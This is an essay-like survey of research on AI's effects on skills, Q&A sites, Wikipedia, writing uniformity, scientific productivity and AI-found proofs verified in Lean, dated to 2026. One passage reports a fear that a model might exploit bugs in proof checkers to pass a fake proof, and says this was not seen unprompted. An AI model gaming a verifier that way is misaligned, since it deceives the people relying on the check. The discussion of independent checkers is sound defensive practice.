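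The people in almost all these studies were learners who failed to acquire a skill, whereas Stiegler's word "proletarianization" suggests people losing one they had. The clearest evidence of that loss comes from medicine, though the tool involved was software that marks suspicious spots on a video, not a language model. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the software arrived, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4 per cent of examinations. A few months after it arrived, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. This decline closely matches Stiegler's idea, but it does not prove that the software caused a loss of skill, because the patients or the workload may have changed too.

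Nobody yet knows how common such losses are among people who use language models at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that AI companies can see what millions of people ask their programs to do, but not what those people can do afterwards. Experimenters can measure that, but only in a few hundred people at a time.

### An empty question board

A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot may lose nothing. But if she had asked on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, thousands of others might have read the reply, and they could have corrected it or voted it down. AI companies trained their models partly on the site's public answers.

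In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated how much ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow. They compared the site with similar ones in Russian and Chinese, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back as much as beginners did, and the average post's ratings did not change, so the decline was not limited to trivial questions.

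The number of questions asked on the site has since fallen from about 200,000 a month at its peak, around 2014, to fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation, because the decline began years before its release. Newcomers had long complained that moderators closed their questions as duplicates, often rudely, though with more than twenty million questions already asked, many new ones were duplicates. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, found that programmers' groups on the discussion site Reddit had not declined in the same way, and think this is because people go there for company as well as answers.

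The old answers are still online, and language models can learn about new software from its manual or by running it, so programmers may go on getting correct answers. But they lose the argument below the answer, where somebody explains why the popular solution is dangerous. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who can get reliable answers have less reason to understand them, and that if enough people stop trying to, a society has fewer members who can say why its beliefs are true. The empty question board does not prove this, since programmers can also ask a chatbot for reasons. But other people no longer see the reply, and a few companies now hold the record of what programmers find difficult, which used to be public.

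Wikipedia has held up much better. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human visits had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. It blamed search engines that show answers directly, often using Wikipedia's own material, and young people looking for information on video sites. The figure is uncertain because many programs that copy the site are designed to look like human readers. The foundation reached it only after finding that bots had caused most of a surge in apparent human visits that spring.

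The Pew Research Center found support for the explanation about search engines in the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it did not. However, Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and people may be quicker to consider those answered even without a summary.

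Wikipedia can lose readers without losing editors. Liang Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's writing lost more readers and edits than the others. But this was a difference between kinds of article, and Wikipedia as a whole has not had a decline comparable to Stack Overflow's collapse.

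The two sites probably differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. People went to Stack Overflow with problems, and they had no reason to go once a chatbot could solve them. People edit Wikipedia's article on Danzig because they care about Danzig, and a chatbot's answer doesn't remove that reason. Chatbots may harm Wikipedia more slowly by drawing away readers, since every editor starts out as one. Wikipedia's editors have also had to deal with AI-generated articles posted without checking. In August 2025, those on the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete the obvious cases without the usual week of discussion. Stiegler's prediction of decay fits Stack Overflow, which depended on its users' unsolved problems, but so far it fits Wikipedia poorly, where contributors like the work.

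### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

Alombert also predicts that texts will become more uniform. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) share this worry in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* and cite some of the experiments supporting it. In one, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked 38 writers for short argumentative essays. Some wrote alone, some with suggestions from GPT-3, and some with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human ratings. Essays written with InstructGPT resembled one another more than essays written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 did not.

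This result supports Alombert's prediction and undermines her explanation. If uniformity came from averaging past writing, plain GPT-3 should have caused it too, but only the model trained by reward did. Padmakumar and He also found that the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, and that the sameness was in what the program added.

Writers may benefit from using AI, and so have a reason to use it, even if it makes their work less varied as a group. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories and let some of them ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more similar to one another.

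Using several models may not solve this. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models fifty times each for a metaphor about time. Nearly all the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. This result counts against Farrell and colleagues' hope that models with different perspectives could preserve variety by debating one another, at least if companies train the models in similar ways. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, mention another kind of sameness, in which writing assistants push people outside the West towards Western styles.

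All these researchers gave many people or models the same short task, which makes similarities easy to measure but probably exaggerates them. Two people who ask for help with their own memoirs start with different material, because they have lived different lives. The experiments also compare texts, not their writers' ideas, and a person who accepts a dull sentence from a program may still have ideas of her own.

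### Groups that use a language model to agree

The software in these writing experiments dealt with one person at a time. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a program they built that takes in a whole group's opinions. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people should settle public questions by giving each other reasons.

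A small group gets a question, such as whether the state should provide free childcare, and each member writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the program selects the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticize it in writing, the program revises it, and they vote on the result.

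More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the program's statements to ones written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards. The statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. However, the human mediators were other participants, so the experiments do not show that the program would do better than a professional mediator.

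This use of a language model lets people contribute, in Stiegler's sense, more than an ordinary chatbot does, because each member's words change what the others read and the members judge the resulting statement. But the members of Tessler's groups never speak to one another. They only have to react to a draft, while the editors who argued over Danzig had to answer people who disagreed with them. The program also does the hardest part of the interpreting, finding a position that people who disagree could share. The members may therefore reach an agreement without gaining any practice in doing so themselves.

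A later project left more of the work to people. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked its residents what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 took part, out of a population of under 80,000. They submitted about 4,000 ideas on a website and voted on each other's more than a million times. Jigsaw, a part of Google, then used language models to sort the ideas by topic and summarize where people agreed. No council could have read so many votes and comments by hand in a few weeks. Residents could not reply to each other, because the designers wanted to prevent quarrels.

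## What language models have changed in scientific research

Stiegler thought that new interpretations came from people replying to one another, as scientists do for much of their working lives. He made no forecast about language models in science, but three predictions follow from his account of automated analysis. Scientists will produce more, because machines will do more of the work. Fewer of them will understand the theory behind their results, because they can get results without it, as Anderson had hoped in "The End of Theory". They will also ask fewer new questions, because programs continue existing patterns and, in Stiegler's view, only interpretation breaks with them.

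In *Nature* in 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised much the same worry from a different starting point. They described "illusions of understanding", in which scientists who use AI believe they understand more than they do. A biologist whose program predicts which drugs will bind to a protein may think she knows why they bind. She may also think she has considered every promising hypothesis when she has considered only those the program can test. If many laboratories rely on the same few programs, the result could be the narrowing of methods and theories that *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes. People don't notice their own illusions, so asking scientists whether AI has helped them would not show whether it has.

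### The range of questions

Researchers can measure output and breadth more easily than understanding. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), by Hao, Xu and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, from biology to geology. The team trained a program to detect AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 papers, fewer than one in a hundred. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Young researchers who used it took about 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others.

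To compare the range of topics, another program turned each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with similar papers close together. For each batch of papers, Hao and colleagues measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.6 per cent shorter for papers that used AI than for other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less, which may mean that researchers were gathering around a popular result without building on each other's work. AI had spread most where data were plentiful, and Hao and colleagues fear that scientists will neglect questions with little data.

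The study's comparison does not establish its summary's claim that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". Papers that use AI can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without narrowing science as a whole, especially when they are such a small share of it. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the total range would not shrink at all. Some of the similarity may also come from the abstracts' descriptions of the method, since two papers that mention neural networks look more alike than their subjects are.

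The career figures have a different problem. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may have more money, better data or more ambition. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, but they accept that they cannot fully establish its cause. Most of their data also come from before ChatGPT. One of the most common methods in the papers they studied, the support vector machine, learns from labelled examples to sort measurements into groups. It cannot suggest a hypothesis or write up the results, so its effects are a poor guide to those of a language model. The early data on language models look similar, but they cover only a couple of years.

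Older kinds of AI do not always narrow the range of research either. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins, which otherwise have to be worked out by slow experiments. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose shape had been unknown grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose shape was already known. AlphaFold drew scientists to neglected proteins by supplying data that had been missing. Scientists also kept working out protein shapes by experiment at almost the same rate as before.

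How researchers use AI seems to matter too. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) studied more than a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. It defines creativity as novelty combined with citations, so part of this lead may only reflect how fashionable AI is. Papers that applied existing AI as a tool tended to combine earlier knowledge in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to their own problem introduced more new phrases. A new phrase is a crude sign of a new concept, but the finding fits Stiegler's view that inventing categories is the hardest work to delegate.

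The best evidence on whether research has narrowed since ChatGPT is reassuring so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the vocabulary of 2.5 million complete papers from 2015 to 2025. Papers in physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since long before 2022, and that trend has slowed slightly. Papers in health and life sciences seemed to become much less varied after 2022, but most of that decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about such things as licences and contributors' roles. However, the method could easily miss a narrowing within one specialty, because two papers picked at random share so few terms that nearly every pair scores close to the maximum difference.

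### The number of papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied only language models. They collected 2.1 million papers posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review. To detect language model use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They counted authors as users from the first month in which one of their abstracts looked machine-assisted. After that month, users' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN, relative to that of similar non-users.

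*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that dating adoption by an author's first flagged abstract can make productivity appear to rise when it has not. Suppose the detector is worthless and flags one abstract in ten at random. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 10 per cent chance of a flag, while an author who posts three has a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. The month before serves as the baseline, and because it must have no flag, it tends to be quiet. In a simple version of the paper's model, average output in the baseline month is 0.9 times the usual level, so a return to normal looks like a rise of 11 per cent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

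Renault and colleagues then replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Authors seemed to produce about 45 per cent more after first using one of these words, compared with the 43 per cent the team had found with a detector of the original kind.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the problem was real but denied that it explained everything. They compared their detector with a random flag applied at the same rate, and the gain in output was still about 13 per cent higher with the detector. They also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 between early 2022 and early 2024, so that the date of the flag could not distort the result. Output rose by 17 per cent, though some of that could reflect a general rise in the number of papers. Their most cautious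 comparison gave 7 per cent. The use of language models is probably associated with a modest increase in output, well below the original figures. The models may not have caused even this increase, since a researcher may turn to ChatGPT because she already has three papers to finish.

Their finding about style does not depend on the dates. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to get into a journal or conference if they showed no sign of a language model, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex prose used to be weak evidence that somebody had taken care over a paper, and editors are losing that evidence just as they have more papers to judge.

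*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) covers grant proposals from two large American universities. Proposals with heavy use of a language model were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding from the National Institutes of Health than those with light use, even when the same researchers had submitted both. Heavy use made no clear difference at the National Science Foundation.

Kusumegi and colleagues' data on references count against the prediction that language models will lead to fewer new questions. Authors who used language models were 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average four and a half months newer and slightly less well known. This suggests that the programs help researchers find work beyond what is usually cited. But researchers have always been able to cite books without reading them, and language models can now find the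 books for them too.

### Scientists at work

Publication data cannot show how scientists arrive at a result or how well they understand it. To learn more about both, Ferret, Abry and colleagues observed a two-day hackathon at the École normale supérieure in Lyon in July 2025 for their paper *Ce que l'IA fait à l'écriture scientifique* (2025). Thirty-two people took part, including the organizers, from fields as far apart as physics and literature. Five teams used language models to study material such as accounts of dreams and recordings of museum tours.

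One team wanted to know which of three English translations of Zola's novel *La Curée* was the most literal. Its two translation specialists knew what they meant by "literal", but their colleagues did not, and the program had no definition of it. The team worked out criteria on a whiteboard, such as whether a translation had more or fewer words than the original and how closely it followed the French syntax. These were only clues, since "Je ne sais pas" has four words and its ordinary translation, "I don't know", has three. But having to instruct a machine made the specialists explain to colleagues from fields such as computing and biogeography what they normally left unsaid. Breaking an expert judgement into separate elements like this is grammatization, and in this case the people in the room learned something from it.

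The programs also split up the teams' discussions. A chatbot converses with one person at a time, so one member usually typed while others started their own conversations. The teams had to put instructions and answers on a screen or whiteboard to resume a shared discussion. Some judgements were rather quick. When the program produced a statistical chart of the dreams, someone remarked that it was clean and looked like a real one. That is close to an illusion of understanding, though Ferret and colleagues report that participants generally checked answers against the data. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and none had time to write a full paper.

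For *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025), Skogvoll and Odden interviewed twelve professors at a Scandinavian university in 2024. The professors used AI for tasks such as fixing code, summarizing papers and polishing English. One of them sketched Feynman diagrams, which show how particles interact, and had a program turn the sketches into code for typesetting. He still had to know the physics to draw the diagrams, and few physicists would mind losing the skill of typesetting them.

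The professors worried far more about their students than about themselves. Eight had moved to supervised or oral exams or decided to keep them. Another had hoped students would use AI for Socratic discussions of physics problems, but almost none did. The greater worry about students is reasonable, because a professor who delegates a calculation has already learned to do it. But the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without their software were experienced too, and interviews can't show whether professors are losing skills they no longer practise.

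Research in some fields is mostly interpretation. In *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025) suggest that historians could use language models to trace how scientists have used a word like "energy" in different periods. The models could process more texts than a historian could ever read, but she would still decide what the changes meant. Simons and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on recent text may obscure older meanings. A historian who no longer reads the old texts herself would have trouble noticing this.

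### Is writing a paper part of thinking it through?

"Writing is thinking", a June 2025 editorial in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, argues that writing a paper makes researchers put years of data in order and so work out their main message. If a language model writes the paper, readers may be getting the program's thoughts instead of the researchers'. Ferret and colleagues defend a similar view, drawing on Goody.

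A researcher might write "The effect disappeared in older mice because" and find that she cannot finish the sentence. She learns that she has no explanation, and she may go back to the laboratory to look for one. A language model would have finished the sentence for her, probably with a plausible explanation.

The editors' own evidence was weaker than this. They cited research in which writing by hand produced more widespread connections in the brain than typing did, but scientists were typing their papers long before ChatGPT.

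Many papers also have a dozen authors, of whom one or two write the first draft. The others evidently think about the work without drafting it, by planning experiments, arguing in meetings and correcting their colleagues' drafts. In physics, much of the thinking goes into equations, code and graphs. Stiegler's broad sense of writing includes these, so his argument covers them as well as prose. It would apply equally to a physicist who wrote every word of her paper but did not understand the code behind it.

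The most important reply concerns scientists who must write in a foreign language. In a 2023 survey of 908 environmental scientists by Tatsuya Amano and colleagues, non-native speakers were about two and a half times as likely as native speakers to have had a paper rejected because of its English. In Kusumegi and colleagues' original study, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43 to 89 per cent after adopting a language model, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The problem Renault and colleagues identified may exaggerate this gap. The false gain grows with the share of an author's papers that the detector flags, and people writing in a second language may use language models for more of their papers.

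The editors accepted that language models can help with grammar and readability, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests. A chemist who works out her argument in Korean and asks for an English version has done the thinking that the editors want to protect. But she depends on the program to preserve her argument, and the people who most need help with their English are also the least able to spot a small change of meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that using AI can change the conclusions scientists draw, and that reviews written by language models already affect the standards that reviewers apply to everyone's papers.

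### Agents that carry out whole studies

Scientists can now hand over much more than the writing to language models. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet et al., 2026) describes teams of AI agents in which one proposes a model, another looks for inconsistencies, a third tests the predictions against data, and a fourth coordinates them. Some of the researchers built one such system, Denario, which searches the literature, writes and runs code, and analyses the results. They asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a kind of physical instability, and it found them on its own.

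The cosmologist Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, recalls a colleague's delight at finishing in a day what used to take three months. He fears that scientists who hand their reasoning to AI agents will lose their sharpness, and that students will become "little more than prompt engineers". Universities might then spend money on computing instead of doctoral students. He also expects a flood of papers, and quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan's prediction that AI agents will eventually write all the papers and other agents will read and summarize them.

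Some of Trotta's evidence is weak. To show a loss of sharpness, he relies partly on Kosmyna's small study of essay writers. He also argues that agents cannot handle truly new problems, and that in one test they reproduced less than 20 per cent of the astrophysics research. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had defeated people for decades, so that part of his case is out of date. His main argument, which does not depend on agents' limitations, is that universities exist to advance knowledge for human beings and to educate them, and a discovery that nobody understands does neither. He therefore wants scientists to use AI with restraint and keep doing the hard reasoning themselves.

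Jimenez and colleagues want to develop AI scientists and reform the institutions around them. They say that AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", a phrase they borrow from the biologist Stuart Kauffman for everything that existing knowledge already makes thinkable, and they admit that most research papers only explore this too. Under their proposal, people would decide which possibilities matter, invent new ways of framing problems, and take responsibility for the results. These tasks are very close to what Stiegler reserved for reason, and reserving them for people has the same weakness, because a scientist can also ask an agent for a new framing.

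Their proposed reforms include a machine-readable record of how AI contributed to each paper, with code that others can rerun. Automated checks of data, statistics and references would leave reviewers more time for judgement. An AI agent would need a person's recorded permission before starting a physical experiment. Funders would support unusual methods. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Requarth gives a reason to put institutions first. He cites a comparison that likens speeding up science with AI to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

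More studies may not bring more knowledge if the AI agents running them make the same mistakes. Suppose each study of a drug has its own error, typically about 10 points, and a 3-point error shared with every other study because all the agents favour the same method. Averaging 100 studies reduces the individual errors to about 1 point, since 10/√100 = 1, but leaves the shared error at 3. Averaging 10,000 studies would hardly improve the estimate. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) presents a simulation built on this idea, in which AI also tends to suppress findings of no effect. Knowledge in the simulation is greatest when scientists use a moderate amount of AI. On a scale where 1 means the field's estimates are exactly right, knowledge falls to 0.56 with full automation, or to 0.76 if the agents report findings of no effect. The results assume that agents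 share errors, and real agents may share them more or less than the simulated ones do.

Jimenez and colleagues take Trotta's fear seriously, writing that scientists who hand their struggles to machines may lose their patience with uncertainty and their ability to have original ideas. They disagree with Trotta mainly over whether scientists can keep those abilities while agents do most of the routine research. Scientists have usually learned which questions matter by spending years on some that didn't. Jimenez and colleagues call for new kinds of training, but none of their seven recommendations explains how students would develop that judgement if agents had done the routine work.

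Hao and colleagues' data give Trotta some support. Teams that used AI averaged two junior scientists, compared with nearly three in other teams, while the drop in senior scientists was much smaller. But most of the AI was of older kinds, and computational projects may need fewer people. Junior scientists who used AI were also more likely to go on to lead projects, though that figure excludes people who never got a place on a team.

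## Mathematical proofs found by AI and what people understand of them

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so people can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. Biologists cannot get the same certainty about a program's prediction, however many laboratory tests it passes. Mathematics is therefore the clearest test of whether a correct result is worth having when nobody understands it. This question became practical in the autumn of 2026, when AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

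In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and that this matters more than correctness. One of his examples was the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Thurston thought that mathematicians disliked the proof because it explained so little, and that few of them doubted the result.

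Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems about foliations (divisions of a space into layers) faster than he explained them. Within a few years, many other researchers had left the subject, partly because they expected him to solve its remaining problems and partly because his papers were hard to learn from. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time teaching people his way of thinking, and others used it to prove theorems.

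### What Lean checks

Most of the famous proofs of 2026 came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, since each is twice a whole number. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. In Lean she has to justify every step, even taking the 2 outside the brackets, with a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

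Lean does what Stiegler called analytic certification, checking against existing criteria, which he thought people could sometimes leave to machines. But Lean does not check whether a statement is the one its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. A careless translation into Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes 0³ + 0³ = 0³ a solution. Lean accepts this translation as a well-formed statement even though it is false, and a person has to read it to notice the mistake.

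Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed just to state it fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He writes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's program proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. But it also means that people are beginning to rely on the machine to confirm that the statement is right, which is the one part of the job Lean leaves to them.

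The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has retracted three of the manuscripts that had no Lean code.

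### Learning a proof about 3-SAT

Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a kind of puzzle called 3-SAT. In one example, a cook has a list of dishes and a set of rules such as "serve soup, or serve fish, or leave out the cheese". Each rule mentions three dishes, and the puzzle is to find out whether any menu obeys all the rules. With 3 dishes there are 2³ = 8 possible menus, and with 30 there are more than a billion.

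Some methods are faster than trying every menu, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how fast any method can be. They hypothesized that, for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for the hardest puzzles with n dishes. If c were 0.1, adding ten dishes would double the minimum number of steps. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

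OpenAI's method needs roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n)/√(log n) steps, so the fraction (log log n)/√(log n) takes the place of c. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant factor that the formula leaves open, the fraction for 65,536 dishes is 4/4 = 1, which is no improvement on trying every menu. For 2²⁵⁶ dishes, it is 8/16, or one half. The fraction keeps shrinking towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be right and the hypothesis is false. But no cook will ever have 2²⁵⁶ dishes, a number with 78 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the software people already use for such puzzles. Nearly all the value of the result therefore lies in what people can learn from it.

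People started learning from the proof at once. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted their own proofs. Both gave up some of the algorithm's speed to simplify the argument, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's as the place to start for anyone who wanted to understand it. Bernardo Subercaseaux had also noticed that the result implies something new about how quickly an ordinary computer can imitate an idealized one that always guesses right. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed to an even simpler refutation. By then, a blogger with a doctorate in physics had written a rough outline of the argument for general readers, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026).

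This is a good example of interiorization, because people took in an idea a machine had produced and made it easier for others to take in. A simpler proof is not conclusive evidence of understanding, since a language model can also simplify proofs. Subercaseaux's observation is better evidence, because it applies the idea to a problem the original proof did not address.

Most people took the result on trust, including Fortnow, who had not verified the proof when he declared the hypothesis "toast". Anthropic posted its paper on a website called Hexagon, with the label "Human understanding: some parts" beside the title. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and another specialist, Ryan Williams, to verify and study its proof.

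Mathematicians also took results on trust before AI found any. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated proofs. As a new doctoral student in 1985, he spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, after he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. What Husserl called reactivation, seeing for oneself why something is true, evidently takes more than going through every step.

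### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

People have had much less success so far with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. If Riemann was right, the error at a million is at most about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

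On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude". According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge started Claude on an easier version of the problem, then moved it to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

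Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge had tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge called this version an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about seven years.

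Checking it took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four steps:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code on their own machines and got the same file.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
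4. Several separately written checkers went through the whole proof, in case Lean's own kernel had a bug.

The last step was a sensible precaution. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people feared that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had never seen a model try this without being told to. His checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

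In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranks three AI-assisted results, all released on 20 November, by how far people had "digested" them. The most digested is a proof about the flow of idealized fluids, which Alpöge and two colleagues had written up for human readers. Next is a proof about more realistic fluids, which people can read with effort and whose general strategy is clear. The least digested is the Riemann proof, which Tao expects will take some time to understand, though he notes that mathematicians can at least put questions to Alpöge. In September, Tao had learned the key ideas of an earlier AI-assisted proof by phone from one of its authors, Tristan Buckmaster, and called this a "refreshing change" from communicating through AI (Tao, 2026).

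Even when there is a written version, it does not always help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the solution OpenAI announced in September to a famous problem about fluids. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem is still true, because Lean checked a valid proof of it, but someone who learns the argument from the written version is studying an uncertified text.

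### Whose ideas were they?

People contributed very different amounts to these results. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while writing about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Alpöge, by contrast, guided Claude for months. The earlier proof that Buckmaster explained to Tao extended a method that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

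The results OpenAI released on 6 October also seem to have needed little human guidance. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that most of them came from a single prompt. Fortnow's list of the results that came with Lean code includes a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain puzzles, and a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. The method taught in schools needs about n³. For tables with 10,000 rows, the new method takes a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

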